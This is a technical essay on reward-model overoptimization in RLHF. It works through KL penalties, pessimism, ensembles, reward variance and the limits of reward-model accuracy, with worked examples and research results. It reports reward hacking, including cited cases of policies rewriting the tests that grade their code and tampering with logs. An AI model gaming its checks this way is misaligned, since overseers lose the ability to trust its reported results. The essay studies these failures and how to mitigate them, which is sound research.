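Scale drift belongs in two rows because it can cause two different problems. Training can exploit the smoothing in a smoothed loss, lowering the loss by shrinking or enlarging the predictions. Large predictions can also make the gradient vanish, in which case the model just stops learning.

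High regret in rare cases does not count as exploitation if average regret is low on new data, because the loss then measures what it is meant to measure. An attack on the features does count, but the attacker does the exploiting, and only after training has ended.

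## Reward models as predictions and policy optimization as solver

Measuring regret on new data requires the true costs. Developers of language models don't have these, but most of their pipeline has the same structure as predict-then-optimize. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, describe the usual way to build a reward model. Developers take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that returns a single number, and fit the result to people's comparisons. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, a person shown outputs $y$ and $y'$ for prompt $x$ prefers $y$ with probability

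$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}$$

where $r$ is the ground-truth reward. The developers choose the scores that make the recorded preferences most probable. This is two-stage training, because the policy plays no part in the fit.

| Predict, then optimize | Reward learning |
|---|---|
| Features, such as weather and traffic | The prompt |
| True cost of every route | Ground-truth reward of every possible output |
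| Predicted costs | The reward model's scores |
| Feasible set | All the outputs the policy could produce, and mixtures of them |
| Solver | Policy optimization |
| Decision | The trained policy |
| Regret | True value of the best policy minus that of the trained policy |

For a single prompt, a policy is a list of probabilities, one per output. Its expected reward is linear in those probabilities, just as a route's travel time is linear in the roads it uses. Without a KL penalty, the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output. The penalty smooths this choice, much as a quadratic term smooths a linear solver. Developers usually remove the smoothing after training in decision-focused learning, but in policy optimization the smoothed solution is the policy that people use.

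Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons give information only about differences in reward, so an error that adds the same amount to every output's score for a prompt changes neither the fit nor the policy. Although doubling every predicted travel time leaves the route unchanged, doubling every score has the same effect as halving the KL penalty.

### The argument

The case for applying the lessons of decision-focused learning to reward models has three premises and a conclusion:

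1. A reward model is a prediction that feeds an optimizer.
2. The optimizer selects for the reward model's errors.
3. Accuracy on the training data does not control the errors where the optimizer goes.
4. Developers should therefore judge reward models, and perhaps train them, by the policies they produce.

Each step faces a serious objection: outputs are open-ended, optimization is only partial, the KL penalty keeps the policy near the data, and nobody observes the true reward.

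### Open-ended outputs

A route planner predicts costs for a fixed set of roads, but a language model can write almost anything. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about $10^{470}$ possible outputs of 100 tokens, so a reward model has to score outputs unlike any that people have compared.

This makes the grid of 40 roads a poor guide. The search for new robot designs, in which gradient ascent exploited a network's errors, is a closer match. Because of this objection, results that assume recorded costs for every option mostly do not carry over.

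A policy's output can sometimes change the measurement used to score it, whereas a driver's choice of route cannot alter the road sensors. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) includes cases in which a policy rewrites the tests that grade its code or tampers with logs. Treating the score as a prediction fixed before the solver runs leaves out part of what goes wrong in these cases.

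### Partial optimization

The optimizer's curse concerns a solver that takes the option with the highest estimate, but policy optimization rarely maximizes the reward model's score fully. Developers stop reinforcement learning after a limited number of steps. Another common method, best-of-$n$ sampling, draws only $n$ outputs from the policy and keeps the one that scores highest.

Moderate selection can favor errors and still improve the outputs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score equal to the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. The expected true reward rises with the score at a rate equal to the true reward's share of the variance, which is also the factor in Smith and Winkler's shrinkage formula. If half the variance is noise, each extra point of score raises the expected true reward by half a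 point, so the policy keeps improving, but by less than its developers would expect from the score.

The premise is therefore true, but optimization makes outputs worse only if errors become especially large or common among high-scoring outputs. That can happen when the highest-scoring outputs are unusual and the training data barely cover them.

### What the KL penalty does

The KL penalty is meant to prevent this, and a short derivation shows its exact effect. For one prompt, let $q(y)$ be the reference probability of output $y$, $\hat r(y)$ its score and $b$ the strength of the penalty. Written out, the objective of policy optimization is

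$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\hat r(y) \;-\; b\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}$$

Define a new distribution, with $Z$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{q(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/b}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y q(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/b}$$

Since $\hat r(y) = b\log\big(Z\,\pi^*(y)/q(y)\big)$, the objective becomes

$$b\log Z \;-\; b\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which multiplies each output's reference probability by $e^{\hat r(y)/b}$ and rescales.

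Two outputs with the same score keep their original probability ratio. If a reward model gives a valid proof and a fabricated one the same score, this optimization does nothing to favor the valid proof. An output whose score is $e$ points too high gets $\exp(e/b)$ times its proper weight before rescaling.

The penalty protects against rare bad outputs, but the score needed to offset an output's rarity grows only logarithmically. An output with reference probability $q$ gets a weight of 1, equal to the total weight of the reference distribution before reweighting, once its score reaches $b\ln(1/q)$. With $b=1$, that score is 4.6 for a one-in-a-hundred output and only 13.8 for a one-in-a-million output.

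### A case with three outputs

Suppose the reference policy produces three outputs with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1. The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the third a score of 3.

This reward model looks good on ordinary data. It correctly ranks about 89% of pairs of different outputs sampled from the reference policy. Those are the pairs that consist of the first two outputs, and it is wrong on every pair that includes the third. The table shows what happens when the penalty weakens.

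| Penalty $b$ | Probabilities of the three outputs | KL divergence | Average score | True value | True value with correct scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 2 | 0.82, 0.14, 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.095 | 0.135 |
| 1 | 0.67, 0.18, 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.033 | 0.210 |
| 0.5 | 0.16, 0.12, 0.72 | 2.84 | 2.28 | −0.60 | 0.424 |

With a strong penalty ($b=2$), the policy is better than the reference. Below about $b=1.3$ it is worse than the reference, and below 0.91 its true value is negative. The average score keeps rising as $b$ falls, so a developer who watches only the score sees steady progress.

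The last column shows how the penalty limits the true value. At $b=2$, even a perfect reward model would bring it only to 0.135, although the second output is worth 1. A developer would want a weak penalty with a perfect reward model and a strong one with this reward model, but cannot tell from 89% accuracy on sampled pairs which case applies.

Best-of-$n$ sampling does much better with the same faulty scores. It chooses the third output whenever that output is sampled, so its true value is $2(0.99)^n-0.9^n-1$. This peaks at 0.52 with $n=17$ and falls to −0.27 with $n=100$. At $n=17$, the KL divergence from the reference policy is 1.5, and a KL-penalized policy at the same divergence has a true value of −0.27. Best-of-$n$ uses only the order of the scores, so it makes no difference whether the third output scores 3 or 1.01. The penalized policy also depends on the size of the scores, so it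 can do much more harm at the same KL divergence.

### Estimates that converge and a policy that fails

More data would seem to solve the problem, since the reward model should eventually learn that the third output is bad. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that this depends on what the data compare. They assume that the true reward is linear, $\theta^{*\top}\phi(y)$, where $\phi(y)$ is a known list of $d$ features and $\theta^*$ holds the unknown weights. Let $x_i$ now be the difference between the feature vectors of the two outputs in comparison $i$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$ satisfies

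$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left((\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top x_i\right)^2 \;\le\; C\,\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

where $C$ depends on the range of possible rewards. The left side is the average squared error in the predicted reward differences, measured on the pairs that people compared. It goes to zero as comparisons accumulate, and in this sense the estimates converge.

The greedy policy, which always produces the highest-scoring output, can still fail. Their proof uses four outputs:

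| Output | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0 | −0.9 |
| B | 1, 0, 0 | −1 |
| C | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| D | 0, 1, 0 | 0.1 |

People compare A with B $n-1$ times and B with C once. The estimate of the first feature's weight, whose true value is −1, therefore depends on a single noisy judgment. B wins that comparison 27% of the time. When it does and $n$ is large, the estimated weight is positive, and the greedy policy chooses A or B, which are at least 1 point worse than D. Further comparisons of A with B cannot correct this. The average error on the data still shrinks as $n$ grows, because the badly estimated difference appears in only one comparison. Zhu and colleagues prove that the average loss is at least 0.1 for every $n$ above 1.

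Their remedy is pessimism. Instead of trusting one estimate, the method considers every set of weights reasonably consistent with the data, values each policy by the worst case among them, and picks the policy whose worst case is best. This amounts to maximizing

$$\hat\theta^\top(\bar\phi-v) \;-\; f\,\big\lVert \Sigma^{-1/2}(\bar\phi-v)\big\rVert$$

Here $\bar\phi$ is the average feature vector of the policy's outputs, $v$ is a reference vector and $\Sigma$ is the average of $x_ix_i^\top$, which records the directions that the comparisons cover. The factor $f$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. A small multiple of the identity matrix, omitted here, keeps $\Sigma$ invertible.

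With output C as the reference, the penalty on A and B does not shrink as $n$ grows, because only one comparison gives information about the first feature. The penalty on D does shrink, even though no comparison includes D, because D differs from C exactly as A differs from B. The loss of the pessimistic policy is then at most proportional to $1/\sqrt n$.

In general, this guarantee requires the comparisons to cover the best policy's features relative to the reference. They can cover bad outputs poorly, since the penalty discourages the policy from choosing those outputs. If the comparisons carry no information about what makes the best outputs good, pessimism offers no useful guarantee of finding them.

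The theorem strongly supports the premise that accuracy on the training data is not enough, but its remedy is hard to apply. For nonlinear rewards, the error bound includes a term that more data does not eliminate, and Zhu and colleagues note that developers may be unable to run the algorithm directly on a neural network. They see penalties that keep a policy close to its starting point as a practical substitute. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) shows that another regularizer against reward hacking is equivalent to a penalty of the same form, with $\Sigma$ calculated from the model's outputs before reinforcement learning.

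### The overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues had already measured how true reward changes as optimization proceeds. Human judgments were too expensive for this, so they let a large reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. They used this "gold" model to label about 100,000 comparisons, fitted smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimized GPT-3 policies against the proxies. With $d=\sqrt{\text{KL}}$ as the distance from the initial policy, the gold reward followed these curves:

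$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. According to the formulas, the gain returns to zero when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak for best-of-$n$, and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using samples of up to 1,000 outputs, then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

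Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so the true reward declined more slowly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Two policies of different sizes peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, although the larger one gained less from optimization.

Gao and colleagues found that changing the KL penalty altered where training settled but not the gold reward at a given KL divergence, so the penalty acted like early stopping. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings.

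Their calculation shows that ordinary noise cannot explain the decline. They attribute most of it to outputs unlike the training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

### Later tests of the curves

Researchers have since found the rise and fall in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the policies' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well, so these data support the shape more than the exact formula.

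A gold reward model has flaws of its own, but the decline also appears when answers can be checked for correctness. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used best-of-$n$ sampling on school mathematics problems. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 samples.

KL divergence has proved an unreliable measure of overoptimization. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compares ordinary KL-penalized training with a method that rewards varied outputs and has no reference policy. Well-tuned KL-penalized runs stayed close to the reference and remained stable. With the reference-free method, a 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized severely at KL divergences where the 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models did not immediately collapse. These results support using the penalty but do not identify a KL value that is safe for every model.

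Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a given amount of data allows a policy to move. In their theoretical model, outputs have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$. Any policy that uses $M$ comparisons and has a KL divergence of at most $K$ can improve the average reward by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

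where $p$ is the fraction of all outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. The term in $K$ limits how far the policy can favor good outputs, and the other term limits how much the comparisons can reveal about which outputs are good. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, the argument for the limit in $K$ also applies to losses. A small KL budget therefore restricts harm and improvement equally.

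To use the data fully, the KL budget should grow like the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the data justifies an increase of only about 0.7. Nobody knows $p$ for a real system, so we can say how the budget should grow but not how large it should be.

They tested how peak gold reward depends on the number of comparisons, $M$, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and values of $M$ from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, against 57% for a straight line in $M$. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain for that proxy, though $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit better for the larger proxies. If gains were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 would raise them by only 40%.

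These results concern the height of the peak. In the proof, the proxy score is the expected true reward given the comparisons. Like Smith and Winkler's adjusted estimates, this score causes no disappointment on average, and optimizing it harder would never lower the true reward. Real reward models fall short of this ideal, and Aouad and colleagues had to use the gold model to find where each proxy peaked. They also selected or reweighted outputs from a fixed pool rather than training a policy.

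### Ensembles and other forms of pessimism

Pessimism requires an estimate of where the reward model is unreliable. Many developers train several reward models and treat disagreement among them as a sign of unreliability. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes three rules for combining the models' scores that Coste and colleagues tested: average them, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of their variance from the average. The last two rules, which are pessimistic, reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar conclusions but noted that the models in an ensemble can share the same failures.

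Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from one formula. If $J$ reward models give an output the scores $r_1,\dots,r_J$, its pessimistic score is

$$\tilde r = -b\log\left(\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^J e^{-r_j/b}\right)$$

For simplicity, the formula uses the same $b$ as the KL penalty. A very large $b$ gives the average score, and a very small $b$ gives the lowest score. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula gives the average minus $1/(2b)$ times the variance.

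Suppose two reward models give the same scores to the first two outputs in the earlier case but score the third at 7 and −1. Their average is 3, so averaging leaves the true value at 0.033 when $b=1$. The pessimistic formula gives the third output −0.31, which raises the true value to 0.206, close to the 0.210 that correct scores would achieve. If both models score the third output at 3, every rule for combining the scores also gives 3, so the true value does not improve.

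Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how far this limit extends. If each model's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, then

$$\text{variance of the average error} = \sigma^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right), \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho)$$

Averaging more reward models reduces the independent part of their error but leaves the shared part. Disagreement among the models measures only the independent part, so it can be low when the shared error is large. Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. If every model overrates long answers by the same amount, the scores look the same as if long answers really were better. In one of their audits, four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

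They also compared six ways of combining five reward models to choose among 32 answers that a small language model produced for each mathematics problem. Choosing by the plain average gave a correct answer for 10% of the 120 test problems, although at least one of the 32 answers was correct for 37%. None of the other rules did measurably better than the average. Using five models instead of one raised the share of correct answers by about 3 percentage points and clearly reduced the overestimation of the chosen answer. The test was small, and the language model solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so differences between the rules may have gone undetected.

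Yu and colleagues estimate uncertainty without an ensemble by training a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of its prediction error from the score. They trained the network only on the school mathematics problems (GSM8K), then tested it on GSM8K and two other benchmarks. The table shows peak accuracy and accuracy with 512 samples.

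| Rule for choosing an answer | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. But choosing the most typical answer, without any reward score, did almost as well there and better on the two unfamiliar benchmarks, where the reward model's scores made the choice worse. Much of the benefit therefore came from avoiding unusual answers. This is encouraging for tasks where typical answers are usually right, but less so for tasks where the best answer is unusual.

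Conservatism can also fail over longer training. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that models trained more conservatively on fixed data exploited the reward more when training continued on their own new outputs.

Another approach updates the reward model as the policy changes. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, give the reward model access to the policy's internal states and retrain a small part of that model at every step. Win rates rose by 5.2% to 8.0% on a dialogue benchmark and by 6.3% on summarization. But the method uses no new human labels. It treats the output with the highest current score as preferred and the output with the lowest score as rejected. In the three-output case, it would label the bad third output as preferred in every comparison that included it, so retraining would reinforce the error.

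### Judging a reward model without the truth

If accuracy on sampled comparisons can mislead, developers should evaluate the policy that a reward model produces. They don't have the true rewards, so they need a substitute to evaluate it against. Gao et al. and Aouad et al. used a larger reward model, and Yu et al. used tasks with checkable answers.

The choice of substitute can decide the result. Afrin and Shihab kept two reward models from different families out of their ensembles and used them as judges of quality. The two judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so on the open-ended prompts a policy that scored well with one judge would tend to score poorly with the other. Using a single noisy judge also makes the ensemble's members appear to share an error, because the judge's own mistakes enter every comparison.

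Developers can also judge a policy by asking people to compare its outputs with the reference policy's. Training a reward model this way takes far more resources because it creates a bilevel problem, in which developers have to train a policy on each candidate reward model before anyone can judge that reward model.

A reward model that passes evaluation with one optimizer and reference policy may fail with another. In the three-output case, the same scores produced far better results with best-of-17 sampling than with a KL penalty.

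Human comparisons can also be wrong. Gao and colleagues point out that labelers may choose outputs that only appear to do what they want, such as a robot hand that seems to grasp a ball. If developers trained a reward model on how much people approve of the resulting policy, that approval would be the decision loss, and training could exploit errors in people's judgments.

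## Why reward-model accuracy does not settle policy quality

Developers usually compare reward models by accuracy, the share of output pairs that a model ranks in the right order. In the three-output case, a reward model that ranked 89% of sampled pairs correctly could still ruin a policy. Which errors matter depends on the solver, in this case policy optimization. It starts from a particular policy and moves in small steps, so the same error can ruin one policy but not another.

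### How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned one 8-billion-parameter language model into ten reward models, each trained with a different share of its preference labels flipped. Each reward model took a turn as the ground truth while the other nine served as proxies. The researchers measured each proxy's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard benchmark, and compared it with

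$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}})-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{truth}})-J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is the average ground-truth reward, $\pi_0$ is the initial policy, and the other two policies come from optimizing the proxy and the ground truth with identical settings. A value of 1 means that optimizing the proxy achieved the same average ground-truth reward as optimizing the ground truth directly, and a negative value means that it made the policy worse than $\pi_0$.

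The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-$n$ sampling and 0.61 for PPO (a common reinforcement learning algorithm) without a KL penalty. Proxy reward models with similar accuracy still led to quite different policies. This was a favorable test for accuracy, since the reward models differed mainly in how noisy their labels were.

If a reward model's errors were independent, normally distributed noise, its accuracy would determine how much of the possible gain best-of-$n$ achieves. An accuracy of 75% would mean that half the variance in the scores is noise, and best-of-$n$ would achieve 71% of the gain available with perfect scores, for any $n$. Wen and colleagues found cases that did not fit this noise model. With one reward model as the ground truth, the true reward hardly fell as $n$ increased. With another, it fell for nearly every proxy, including proxies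 of similar accuracy.

The comparisons that best predicted results also depended on the algorithm. For best-of-$n$, accuracy was most predictive when measured on pairs of middling and poor outputs. For PPO, which changes the policy more, accuracy on pairs of good and middling outputs was more predictive. Taking the test outputs from the policy's own model did not consistently improve the predictions.

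*R-Align* (2026) used two language models as judges to supervise separate training runs of the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The judges had comparable scores on three benchmarks, and the reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on independent tests while the other collapsed. Better benchmarks may narrow the gap between benchmark scores and policy quality. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its scores track best-of-$n$ and PPO results much more closely than other benchmarks' scores do.

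### Reward variance

One explanation is that accuracy ignores the distance between scores. Policy gradient methods, which include PPO, sample outputs from the policy and raise the probability of those that score above average. If all the likely outputs have nearly the same score, there is little to raise or lower. Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance, which for a prompt $x$ is

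$$\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r_{\text{RM}}(x,y)\right] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\left(r_{\text{RM}}(x,y)-r_{\text{RM}}(x,y')\right)^2\right]$$

Reward variance is half the average squared difference between the scores of two outputs drawn from the policy, so it depends on both the reward model and the policy.

"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?" proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the initial policy's reward variance to the power $-1/3$. Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The bound applies to increases in either the proxy reward or the ground-truth reward, however accurate the reward model is. When the variance is low, the gradient and higher derivatives are small, so the gradient can't grow quickly once training starts. The proof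 assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps.

Suppose a policy produces three outputs with equal probability and has a separate adjustable parameter for each.

| | True reward | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output A | 0 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| Output B | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Output C | 1 | 0.51 | 1 |
| Accuracy | | 100% | 67% |
| Reward variance | | 0.00007 | 0.17 |
| Initial rise in true reward per unit of time | | 0.0011 | 0.028 |

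Model 2 ranks A and B in the wrong order, but a policy trained on it initially improves 25 times as fast as one trained on Model 1. Model 1's scores are the true rewards compressed to a fiftieth of their range, so training on them takes exactly 50 times as long as training on the true rewards. This compression would not change a route solver's output.

Multiplying model 1's scores by 50 would solve the problem here. But in practice, developers estimate the gradient from sampled outputs, and multiplying the scores also multiplies the noise in that estimate. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that rescaling did not change their results. Rescaling to a standard range also fails if a reward model uses most of that range on outputs the policy almost never produces.

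Two further theorems cover policies with a separate parameter for each output. The first shows that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly, as long as the inaccurate model gives one good output a much higher score than everything else. The second shows that which of two reward models is better can depend on the initial policy. If each model rewards a different good output, each works well only for a policy that already produces that output fairly often. Best-of-$n$ is an exception, because a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

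### Testing reward variance

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used a large reward model as the ground truth and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against several proxies. Five were ordinary reward models that differed in how many of their training comparisons used the policy's own outputs. A sixth was the ground truth with its scores squeezed closer together but kept in the same order.

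| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on other outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons from the policy | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Half from the policy | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| None from the policy | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Squeezed ground truth | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed ground-truth reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one proxy worked better than the unsqueezed ground truth. With longer training, the gains from proxies leveled off sooner than those from the ground truth, and the true reward could start to fall.

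Across the six proxies, the increase in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. But among the five ordinary reward models, variance and accuracy on the policy's outputs rise together, so only the artificial sixth model separates them. The experiment confirms that low variance can slow training, but it doesn't show how often real reward models have high accuracy and low variance.

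High variance does not guarantee a good policy either. In a second experiment with four public reward models and several policies, the least accurate reward model had the highest variance for every policy. It produced the largest increase in its own score, but not the largest increase in the true reward. The best reward model differed from policy to policy.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

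Reward variance describes the scores as a whole. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, ask what an error on a single output does. Their theory considers one prompt, exact gradients and a linear softmax policy, in which each output has a list of features and its probability is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of them. The weighted sum is the output's logit. If no two outputs share features, the logit $\ell(y)$ changes at the rate

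$$\frac{d\,\ell(y)}{dt} = \pi(y)\left(r(y)-V\right)$$

where $r(y)$ is the output's proxy reward and $V$ is the policy's current average proxy reward. An output therefore gains or loses according to how far its score is from the average, multiplied by how often the policy already produces it.

Two kinds of error are benign. The first is a wrong score that is still below the policy's initial average. Since the average never falls during training, training keeps pushing the output down whether its score is slightly or extremely low. This is harmless unless the output is actually the best one. The second is a wrong score for an output that the policy almost never produces. However, the probability below which such an error is provably negligible shrinks exponentially with training time. In the three-output case, the overrated output began with a probability of 1% and still dominated the optimal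 policy under a weak KL penalty.

The familiar harmful error is scoring a bad output above the best one, which leads to reward hacking. A less obvious one involves outputs of middling reward. In a simulation by Shang and colleagues, the best output has a reward of 1, a middling one has 0.8 and three bad ones have −1. The table shows the initial rate of change of each logit, first with correct scores and then with the middling output wrongly scored at −1.

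| Output | Initial probability | Correct score | Change in logit | Score with the error | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.095 |
| Middling | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.40 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Each bad output | 0.15 | −1 | −0.15 | −1 | −0.015 |

With correct scores, the middling output's logit rises eight times as fast as the best one's, because the policy produces it ten times as often. The best output's probability falls at first. Once the policy produces the middling output almost every time, the average reward is close to 0.8 and the best output is rare and only slightly better than average, so training stalls. With the error, the best output's probability rises from the start, so underrating a middling output can be beneficial. By the same logic, giving a bad but common output a middling score is harmful, even if the score is too low to cause reward hacking.

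By the theorem behind this example, the delay can be made arbitrarily long by making the best output rarer at the start. If $p$ is its initial probability, training takes time at least proportional to $p^{-14/13}$ with correct scores and at most proportional to $1/p$ with the error. These exponents are close, so the ratio between the two bounds grows by only 19% for each tenfold drop in $p$. The theorem also requires the bad outputs to have a total probability of at most 0.08 in this example, but the simulation stalled even though their total probability was 0.45.

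The example also shows a limit to what reward variance can explain. The run with the error is faster, even though its initial variance is 0.19, compared with 0.82 for the run with correct scores. With correct scores, the variance collapses later, as the policy settles on the middling output.

Real language models share parameters between outputs, which can weaken or strengthen the stall. If the middling and best outputs have similar features, learning one helps with the other. Shang and colleagues tested this on a 1.7-billion-parameter model that had to satisfy two formatting rules at once. When one rule was much easier at the start, giving half credit for each rule could lead the model to learn only the easy one. Rewarding the model only for satisfying both rules taught it both in about half the runs and neither in the rest. With other pairs of rules, half credit worked and rewarding only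 full success failed.

### Accuracy that ignores harmless errors

These categories suggest a different way to count errors. Ordinary accuracy penalizes a reward model whenever it scores the worse output $y^-$ above the better output $y^+$. The harm-aware accuracy that Shang and colleagues propose forgives the mistake if the worse output still scores below the policy's average $\bar V$. A comparison counts as correct if

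$$r(y^-) < \max\left\{r(y^+),\,\bar V\right\}$$

The developer has to sample outputs from the policy to estimate $\bar V$ (the researchers used ten per prompt), so a reward model's accuracy now depends on the policy.

Four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters were trained against each of 13 public reward models, with another reward model as the ground truth. Harm-aware accuracy usually correlated better with the increase in true reward than ordinary accuracy did, but every correlation was below 0.4 and some were negative. With only 13 reward models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.56 to be clearly distinguishable from chance. Accuracy on a public benchmark, RewardBench2, was a much worse predictor of that increase than accuracy on the training prompts.

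The table shows four of the reward models, with their ordinary accuracy on the training prompts and the change in true reward for each policy.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Llama 3B | Llama 1B | OLMo 1B | Qwen 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffsetBias 8B | 86.4% | 0.278 | 0.376 | 0.236 | 2.187 |
| GRM 3B | 85.0% | 0.374 | 0.457 | 0.218 | 2.257 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 82.8% | 0.220 | −1.945 | 0.281 | −0.969 |
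| RM-Gemma 2B | 77.8% | 0.329 | 0.403 | 0.275 | 2.011 |

Of the 13 reward models, InternLM2 was the best for training the OLMo policy. But after the smaller Llama policy was trained with InternLM2, its outputs beat those of the initial policy in only 0.9% of comparisons by a GPT judge. Yet InternLM2's harm-aware accuracy for that Llama policy was 85.0%, higher than that of four reward models that trained it successfully. RM-Gemma had the lowest accuracy of the 13 but was the second-best reward model for training two of the four policies.

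A developer mostly wants to know how much improvement a poor choice of reward model would lose. Choosing the one with the highest ordinary accuracy would have lost 26%, 18%, 16% and 3% of the best available gain for the four policies, in the order of the table. Choosing by harm-aware accuracy would have lost nothing for the two Llama policies, 22% for OLMo and 3% for Qwen. A single comparison out of 500 decided the OLMo choice. Harm-aware accuracy is easy enough to compute to be worthwhile, but it can't replace a test of the trained policy.

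### Robots that open the wrong drawer

Simulated robot tasks offer a clearer test because the simulator records what happened. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer. The reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates the probability of success from images of the attempt.

| Training reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
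|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Simulator's record of task completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

Both of the usual checks passed. Success rose during training, and Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time (this percentage is the AUC, and chance is 50%). But most failures were attempts that achieved little, which are easy to recognize. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, the AUC was only 54%.

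The explanation follows from the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty of strength $b$. While optimization is weak, the share $p(c)$ of an outcome $c$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \log p(c)}{\partial (1/b)} = \mathbb{E}[r\mid c]-\mathbb{E}[r]$$

An outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the average for all attempts was 0.32, so both became more common and attempts that achieved little became less common. A reward model can therefore rank successes above a certain failure and still make that failure more common.

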